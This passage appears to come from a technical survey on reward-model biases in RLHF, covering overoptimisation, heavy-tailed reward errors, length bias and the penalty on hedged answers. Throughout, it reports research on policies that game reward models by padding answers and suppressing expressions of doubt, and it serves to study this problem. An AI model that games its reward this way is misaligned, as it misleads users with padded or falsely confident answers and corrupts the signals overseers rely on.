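The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that meet this condition. In the hedging example, the formula gives a one-point penalty on unhedged answers, which cancels the gap. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement during training, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even if the penalty works perfectly, it only keeps sycophancy at the reference policy's level, so if the reference policy is already sycophantic, the trained policy will be too.

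### When the score rises and quality falls

The reward model's error often grows as the policy moves away from the answers used to train the reward model, although this section has so far treated the error as constant. As the error grows, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the policy's answers falls, which is called overoptimisation.

In the length example, suppose that an answer of L tokens has a true quality of 0.002(L − 200) − 0.00001(L − 200)², which rises up to 300 tokens and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model has learned exactly the straight line that best fits this curve among the reference policy's answers. That line has a slope of 0.002 per token.

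| β | Average length | Gain in reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.0125 | 600 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

Halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 doubles the gain in reward but eliminates the gain in quality. The reward scores rise smoothly throughout, so they don't show this loss of quality on their own.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen quality fall under heavy optimisation, but using human judgments to measure quality throughout optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used them to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored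 the policy's answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The invented length example follows the same formula exactly, with a = 0.14 and b = 0.05, so the peak is at a KL divergence of 2.

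Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The team warns that the penalty's effect may depend on its training settings.

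Gao and colleagues also use length as their example when they explain the decline. They report that in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

The gold model also can't be used to detect errors in human judgment, because it stands in for that judgment and its scores are treated as true quality. If annotators overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident would seem to be improving by this measure.

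Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula relating quality to KL divergence in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not prevent quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse. Smaller models and models trained with a smaller KL budget relied more on length.

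### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Optimisation raises the true reward until it reaches the budget that the data support, and further optimisation selects for the reward model's mistakes. This budget grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to it. By the same formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

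The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxies almost as well.

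The theory assumes that each answer's quality is an independent draw, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise from features such as length, which helps in some cases and hurts in others. The experiments also used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers by e^(r/β), not policy training. The law covers mistakes caused by too little data, not biases that the annotators share.

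### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether the KL penalty can limit the harm from reward errors depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with such errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no improvement in quality.

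Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The reference policy then writes an answer with an error above 10,000 about once in a trillion times. A policy that writes such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, because KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over all answers, and 99.9% of them are unchanged. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000.

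If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty works in the mathematical model used by Kwa and colleagues, and loosening it makes true quality grow without limit. The open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high on one model, Starling 7B. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

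Heavy tails are therefore a poor explanation of the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, suppose an answer's score is its quality plus a normally distributed error. Half the answers are good, with quality 1 and an error whose standard deviation is 1. The other half are bad, with quality 0 and an error whose standard deviation is 2. A randomly chosen good answer then outscores a randomly chosen bad one 67% of the time, but among answers that score 5, bad ones outnumber good ones by about 65 to 1. Confident prose could plausibly produce such errors, because the score of a wrong answer depends on whether its tone hid the mistake from the annotators. Scores would vary less among correct answers, which have no mistake to hide.

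Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyzed how each kind of error affects best-of-N when true quality has an upper limit. At N = 64, about half of the selection weight falls on the top 1% of scores, so the reward model's accuracy matters mainly in that range.

| Reward error | Quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps improving toward the maximum |
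| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Improves, then levels off |
| Heavier tails, independent | Improves, then returns to the average of a random draw |
| Normal, but largest on bad answers | Can end below a random draw |

A test of 13 reward models used five tasks with checkable answers and 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average. When Eurus-RM-7B was used to select the highest-scoring of N answers, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell with every increase in N, by a total of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Failures this severe were therefore rare, at least up to N = 32 and when answers were judged on correctness. The tests did not cover padding or tone in open-ended answers.

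Another response is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives large probability ratios much more weight. In the example with errors above 10,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 14, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02. They prove that this change keeps the reward finite under heavy-tailed errors, and it reduced the problem in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. It helps less against length bias, which can occur without extreme scores. In the length example, every extra token adds the same small amount to the reward.

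### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the exact optimum, but developers stop training well before reaching it. They also train on a limited number of sampled answers. A style that the reference policy uses once in a million answers will probably never appear in the samples, so training cannot reward it, even if it would score highly. The predicted direction of a drift is therefore more reliable than its predicted size, and a figure such as 99.995% describes the limit of training rather than its likely result.

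The formula also assumes that the policy can change its answers to one prompt without changing its answers to others. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that removes a hedge from an answer about history may also make hedges less likely in answers about medicine, even if the reward model scores hedged medical answers higher.

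## Verbosity

The formula predicts that even a slight reward for length makes a policy's answers longer. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured this growth in real training runs and worked out how much of the rise in reward it explained. They started from Llama-7B, a small model by current standards, and trained a separate reward model and policy on each of three sets of preference pairs:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, labelled by people, of long answers to general questions.
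- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on the StackExchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A language model wrote both replies, with an instruction to be helpful for one and unhelpful for the other.

PPO lengthened the answers on all three.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
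| Mean length after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to longer answers | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The test answers had a cap of about 256 tokens, so the Stack policy had reached the limit and might otherwise have written more.

When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO, it added that rolling over might be uncomfortable, that some people choose to lie still and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night, then ended with a summary. But the longer answers were sometimes better. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and wrote a paragraph about the other options.

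### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues calculated the percentages in the table by sorting answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average rewards within each bucket. The average reward in a bucket rises if training improves answers of that length. If training only makes answers longer, more of them fall into buckets with higher rewards, but the average within each bucket stays the same.

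Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1. Training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% and adds 0.1 to every score. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but only 0.1 of that 0.7-point gain, or 14%, comes from higher scores within each length bucket.

Training changed answer lengths so much on WebGPT and Stack that few length buckets held answers from both before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The 2% figure is imprecise, but length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

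The analysis counts the effect of anything that comes with length, such as extra facts, as an effect of length. It shows that the WebGPT policy raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers, but it doesn't show that the added text was padding.

### A reward based only on length

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

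R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

Here len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and the score falls by 1/L for each token above or below that. On WebGPT, any 100-token answer scores 0.64 and any 156-token answer scores 1, whether or not it is correct.

Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI language models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, with the mean length of its answers in brackets.

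| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. A higher win rate after PPO therefore doesn't show that the reward model has learned what makes an answer good. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the learned reward wrote answers nearly twice as long as the length-only policy's, with no measurable advantage.

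The experiment does not establish whether the answers improved, because the judges were language models, which often favour longer answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested as a judge tended to prefer the longer of two spoken answers that had been rated a tie. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, after accounting for which model wrote the answer.

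But a preference for length cannot explain all the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the higher win rate. Repetitive filler would move the policy far from the reference policy, so the policy may have learned to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The RLCD results fit this explanation, since removing the penalty made answers longer and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. No human readers judged the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred the new ones.

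### What it cost to limit length

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop the growth during PPO, in four ways:

- A stronger KL penalty, with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04.
- Reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation.
- A length penalty, which adds (1 − len(y)/N) · σ to the reward. N is roughly the starting model's average length and σ is the running standard deviation of the rewards, so an answer of 2N tokens loses one standard deviation.
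- Omitting long outputs, which swaps any answer more than 24 tokens longer than N for another from the same batch, so that no update encourages it.

Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens, the reward and the win rate against ordinary PPO. Rewards are comparable only within a column. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
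| Starting model | 100; −0.45; 42% | 203; 0.05; 42% | 59; 4.4; 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230; 0.25; 50% | 257; 0.74; 50% | 94; 5.5; 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120; −0.06; 45% | 250; 0.30; 45% | 97; 5.2; 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128; −0.05; 49% | 249; 0.40; 46% | 82; 5.0; 41% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72; 5.2; 44% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127; −0.13; 48% | Failed | Failed |

Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than ordinary PPO. Part of that reward was for length, so a lower reward does not necessarily mean worse answers. On WebGPT, reward scaling and omitting long outputs cut the length by almost half and lowered the win rate by only one or two points, which is within the margin of error. On RLCD, every method lowered the win rate by six to nine points, and the stronger KL penalty did not shorten the answers. If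 the judges favoured longer answers, these figures overstate the loss in quality.

The other interventions changed the reward model's training data. The original data favoured length only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would match the label on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was highest for WebGPT (0.72), whose labels favoured length least, followed by RLCD (0.67) and Stack (0.55).

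To see how a small imbalance became a strong correlation, the researchers tracked the reward model's predictions for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close, so the model had learned little about which answer was better. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when they were wrong. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn from pairs whose quality was hard to judge.

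Balancing the data means discarding pairs until longer answers lose as often as they win, at every size of length difference.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, since choosing the longer answer often gives the right prediction on unbalanced test pairs. On Stack, the policy trained with the less accurate reward model still beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting model's. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

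Another method added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the prompt above a preferred answer to a different prompt. This did not lower accuracy, and it reduced the length correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43. The effect on the policies was inconsistent. WebGPT answers shrank from 230 to 139 tokens with almost no drop in win rate, but RLCD answers grew from 94 to 112 tokens and won 44% of the time.

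When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer. This is good evidence that the growth in length came from the rewards for helpfulness and not from the algorithm, as earlier researchers had often assumed.

### Longer answers without a separate reward model

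In DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no answers during training, so it cannot search for text that a reward model overrates. DPO still lengthened answers on Singhal and colleagues' datasets, raising the mean from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the cause of verbosity by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. The preferred texts were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long. A smaller β produced longer answers.

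The log-ratio that replaces the reward in DPO's loss is an implicit reward. The policy is exactly optimal for this reward, so any tendency it has toward long answers must also appear in the reward. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on answers from the preference data. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward. Testing the reward on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the bias, just as the simulated robots' learned rewards looked accurate on ordinary attempts.

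A simplified calculation shows that a policy can double the length of its answers with a small KL penalty. If each token has a 1 in 80 chance of being the last, answers average 80 tokens. Halving that chance to 1 in 160 doubles the average. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.31, because the probability of each token barely changes. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.03 points of reward.

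Answers also grew early in training, nearly doubling in length within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, and further training increased only the length and the KL divergence. When Park and colleagues added a penalty for each token to the loss, length grew little and the win rate kept rising through two full passes. They suspect that models trained with ordinary DPO quickly learn to write more and then fail to learn subtler preferences.

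Ordinary training still produces the bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 of Anthropic's pairs. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 56.9% when it was shorter. For the one built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did worse than chance when the preferred answer was shorter.

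The team then used each reward model to relabel the same 8,000 pairs and trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. The policy's answers averaged 254 tokens with labels from the ordinary Qwen reward model and 174 with labels from a version corrected for length. Because the training prompts and answers were identical, the 80-token difference came from the labels alone. The ordinary model's scores rose with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. The policy trained on its labels wrote much longer answers than that, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that DPO extrapolates beyond its data. However, Zhao and colleagues measured the policy's answer length and the point where scores levelled off on different prompts.

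Process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than the whole answer, also have a strong length bias, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Some newer reward models penalise padding

The developers of leading reward models now curate their training data against verbosity. Fein and colleagues tested the results on school mathematics, where a solution can be made much longer and still be correct. The test has three steps:

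1. Llama 3.1 8B attempts each problem 100 times, and the researchers sample one correct and one incorrect solution. These average 171 and 184 words.
2. The same model rewrites the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with more explanation and the same final answer. The padded versions average 477 words.
3. A reward model scores all three solutions.

The researchers measured how often the correct solution outscored the incorrect one, first when the correct solution was concise and then when it was padded. The incorrect solution is the same in both comparisons, so a reward model without a length bias should do equally well in both.

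| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

When solutions were similar in length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance. Its 83.7% on padded solutions therefore reflects a preference for length, not mathematical ability. It would probably favour padded wrong solutions too, but the test did not include any.

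The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution on 44% of problems with padding, up from 19% without it. A policy trained against such a reward could learn to leave out useful steps, although Fein and colleagues did not train one. Some of the effect may be legitimate, because a fairly small model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes that a good reward model should penalise.

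Despite the reversal, newer reward models still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. The rank correlations between score and length ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect differences between the prompts. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the relevant one for them.

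Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward on 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. For the newer reward models, it was between −0.06 and +0.13 on general instructions and between −0.02 and +0.03 on mathematics. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with their 2023 reward models, on different prompts and answers. The newer models thus seem nearly neutral toward ordinary differences in length but penalize deliberate padding. This would be close to ideal, but the penalty is large enough to outweigh correctness.

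### How verbose deployed models are

Measuring how verbose a chat model's answer is requires knowing how much text the question needed. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, along with the shortest sufficient answer to each. The prompts are unclear messages that call for a short clarifying question, factual questions with one short answer, and requests for a single line of code. The score for each prompt is the number of characters by which the model's answer exceeds the shortest sufficient one, or zero if the answer is shorter. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores for the three kinds of prompt.

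GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the least verbose of 76 models, with 23 extra characters, compared with 51 for GPT-4 and 87 for GPT-5.2. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a single word, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added bulleted lists of facts about Jupiter.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been through RLHF, so the method does not inevitably produce padding. Verbosity showed no clear trend over time. Across the 57 models with known release dates, its correlation with date was 0.21, too weak to rule out chance. Verbosity varied a lot with the kind of prompt. GPT-5.2 had a median of about 50 extra characters on factual questions and 190 on unclear messages. Many of the models answered unclear messages at length instead of asking what the user wanted. The researchers queried the models without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions),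 so chat products may behave differently.

*LifeSearch* (2026) measured the average length of 12 models' final answers to long research tasks in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most, at 23,679 characters, and Hy3 the least, at 6,522. The 12 models included three pairs of older and newer models from the same family, and the newer model wrote more in each pair.

| Older model | Newer model | Increase in length |
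|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: 7,576 characters | Claude Opus 5: 12,264 | 62% |
| Hy3: 6,522 | Hy4 Preview: 9,959 | 53% |
| GLM-5.2: 8,613 | GLM-5.3: 10,381 | 21% |

These figures do not distinguish padding from more thorough research, because they include no minimum sufficient answer for comparison. A quirk of the loss function in some reasoning training also lengthens answers, so growth in length does not always indicate a biased reward.

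### What readers prefer

When people compare two answers, they still tend to choose the longer one. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. But the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, and one of them sometimes used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and had to be asked for a final answer. Some short answers may therefore have lost because they were poor rather than because they were short.

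Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) controlled for such differences between models in a much larger study, *What Wins a Vote?*, which analysed 127,092 votes on French-language answers from 116 models. They also controlled for formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure. When the difference in length between an answer and its rival increased by one standard deviation in the answer's favour, its odds of winning were 8.3% higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to 52%.

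That estimate may be too low. One of the vocabulary measures is the share of distinct words, which falls automatically as a text gets longer, so some of the effect of length is counted as an effect of vocabulary. Formatting also overlaps with length. Bold text was associated with 20% higher odds when the analysis included only formatting, but 11% when it also included length and language. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that longer answers may be more complete, so these results don't show that voters are biased toward length.

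Length was a poor guide to quality where researchers measured the two separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but not correspondingly safer.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026), by contrast, found that chat models with longer first replies satisfied simulated users less often. Language models played users with different habits and judged 19 chat models, and the rank correlation between first-reply length and satisfaction was −0.82. Reply length had no clear relation to how well the models met the users' needs. The simulated users and judges ran on an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's chat models, and the researchers could not separate this effect from that of length.

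The result also depended on the user. The correlation was −0.84 for a careful planner, −0.51 for an efficient shopper comparing options and −0.25 for a skeptical one. The last is too weak to distinguish from zero. A reward model without information about the user cannot account for these differences.

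## Overconfidence

Overconfidence can appear in a model's token probabilities, in the confidence it states when asked, or in a lack of hedging. A model that wrongly answers that water boils at 80 °C at the top of Everest may assign that answer a probability of 95%, write "9 out of 10" when the user asks how sure it is, and leave out "about" or "I think".

RLHF affects hedging, stated confidence numbers and token probabilities in different ways. A reward model scores only the text of an answer. It can reward a missing hedge on any prompt, but it can reward a high confidence number only if the answer contains one. It does not receive the token probabilities, which change as a side effect of training.

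A model can also have a good internal estimate of its accuracy but state a quite different one. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the network's activations represent the two estimates along almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04).

### Token probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the first kind of overconfidence widely known. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration much worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared the base and post-trained versions of each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in each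 of the four options separately. These are averages over the six models:

| Measure of confidence | ECE of base models | ECE of post-trained chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training raised accuracy by about five percentage points but more than tripled the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before post-training. A model that rated every option at 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, because three of the four options are wrong, and the post-trained models had an ECE fairly close to that.

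The models also stated higher confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, by an average of 18 percentage points.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and often several kinds of reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates two of the stages in one family of models built on Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper measured confidence as the probability the model gave to answers with the same meaning, not as a number the model stated.

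Preference training can sharpen probabilities, as the solution to the training objective shows. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 questions. It gives the more probable answer a probability of 60% each time, and that answer is correct on 60 questions. If the reward model always scores the more probable answer one point higher and β is 0.5, optimal training multiplies that answer's odds by 7.4. Its probability rises to 92%, but that answer is still correct on only 60 questions.

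Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give a related explanation in *Know When You're Wrong*. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. PPO, GRPO and DPO instead shift probability toward whatever earns more reward. Xie and colleagues argue that even slight advantages eventually lead to near-certainty. A KL penalty limits this shift, and in the example it holds the probability at 92%.

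They also trained Qwen3-4B separately with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer label or, for open-ended tasks, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. All the tasks have known answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the training methods than about biased reward models.

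Sharpening can be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that RLHF made a model's multiple-choice probabilities look miscalibrated. Rescaling them all with a single temperature, which flattens every distribution by the same rule, largely fixed the problem, but this kind of rescaling cannot restore hedges that a model has stopped writing.

### The penalty on hedges

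Zhou and colleagues measured how a reward model scores doubt. They took an open-source DeBERTa reward model, asked it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?", and used only the opening words as the reply. An opening such as "I think it's" contains no city, so correctness could not affect the score. Across 30 common phrasings, the average scores were:

| Opening | Average reward |
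|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

Emphatic answers score 3.2 points lower than plain statements, and hedged answers score 5.9 points lower, so the main effect is to penalize expressions of doubt. A policy trained against these scores would learn to state everything plainly, without hedging or emphasis.

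The size of the penalty is harder to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points implies that 99.7% of people would choose the plain version. Annotators showed a much weaker dislike of hedges in the datasets used to train this reward model. The reward model may have exaggerated their preference, or it may give extreme scores to unfinished replies because its training data contained few of them.

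Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring complete answers to questions from four benchmarks on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer had a hedged version, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and a direct version, which began "The answer is". A good reward model may score a right answer higher without the hedge, but it should score a hedged right answer above a wrong one, and a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it.

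| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | Hedged right answer beats a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

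The first two columns of percentages are simple averages over the four benchmarks. All five reward models preferred the direct wrong answer on average, and hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, yet on school math it scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one about 73% of the time.

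The DeBERTa model lost the least accuracy, although it gave hedges such low scores in Zhou and colleagues' test. It barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on these benchmarks, so it had little accuracy to lose.

On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the right answer higher without the hedge 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. This weakens one possible defence of the penalty, that reward models apply it mainly to answers they can recognise as right. The one exception to the general preference for unhedged answers was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues used a single, rather strong hedge, so reward models may penalise a light "about" much less.

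Models trained with RLHF use fewer hedges, though the evidence that RLHF is responsible is thin. Zhou and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-2 models to express their certainty. The versions trained with RLHF wrote more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the base models did the opposite. For GPT-3, they could also test a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which still favoured expressions of doubt. This suggests that RLHF caused the change, but the comparison covers only one family of commercial models, whose versions may have differed in other ways.

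When not instructed to express certainty, the nine deployed models in the study used either kind of phrase in only about 5% of their answers to multiple-choice questions.

### How readers respond to missing hedges

In Zhou and colleagues' quiz on capital cities, people relied on answers that opened plainly about as often as on answers that opened emphatically. Three further experiments tested whether people learn from experience. Each had 25 new participants, who answered 50 questions with help from an AI agent and found out after each one whether the agent had been right. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up.

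| How the agent used its wording | Good decisions while the wording was misleading | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic when right, hedged when wrong | – | 97% over all rounds |
| Five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 questions | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers in the first 20 questions | 66% | 98% |

Hedging right answers did more damage at first than stating wrong answers emphatically, but people recovered fully once the wording became reliable. People who had seen emphatic wrong answers did not recover fully, even after 30 questions with reliable wording. They also became more willing to rely on hedged answers, which were always wrong in this experiment.

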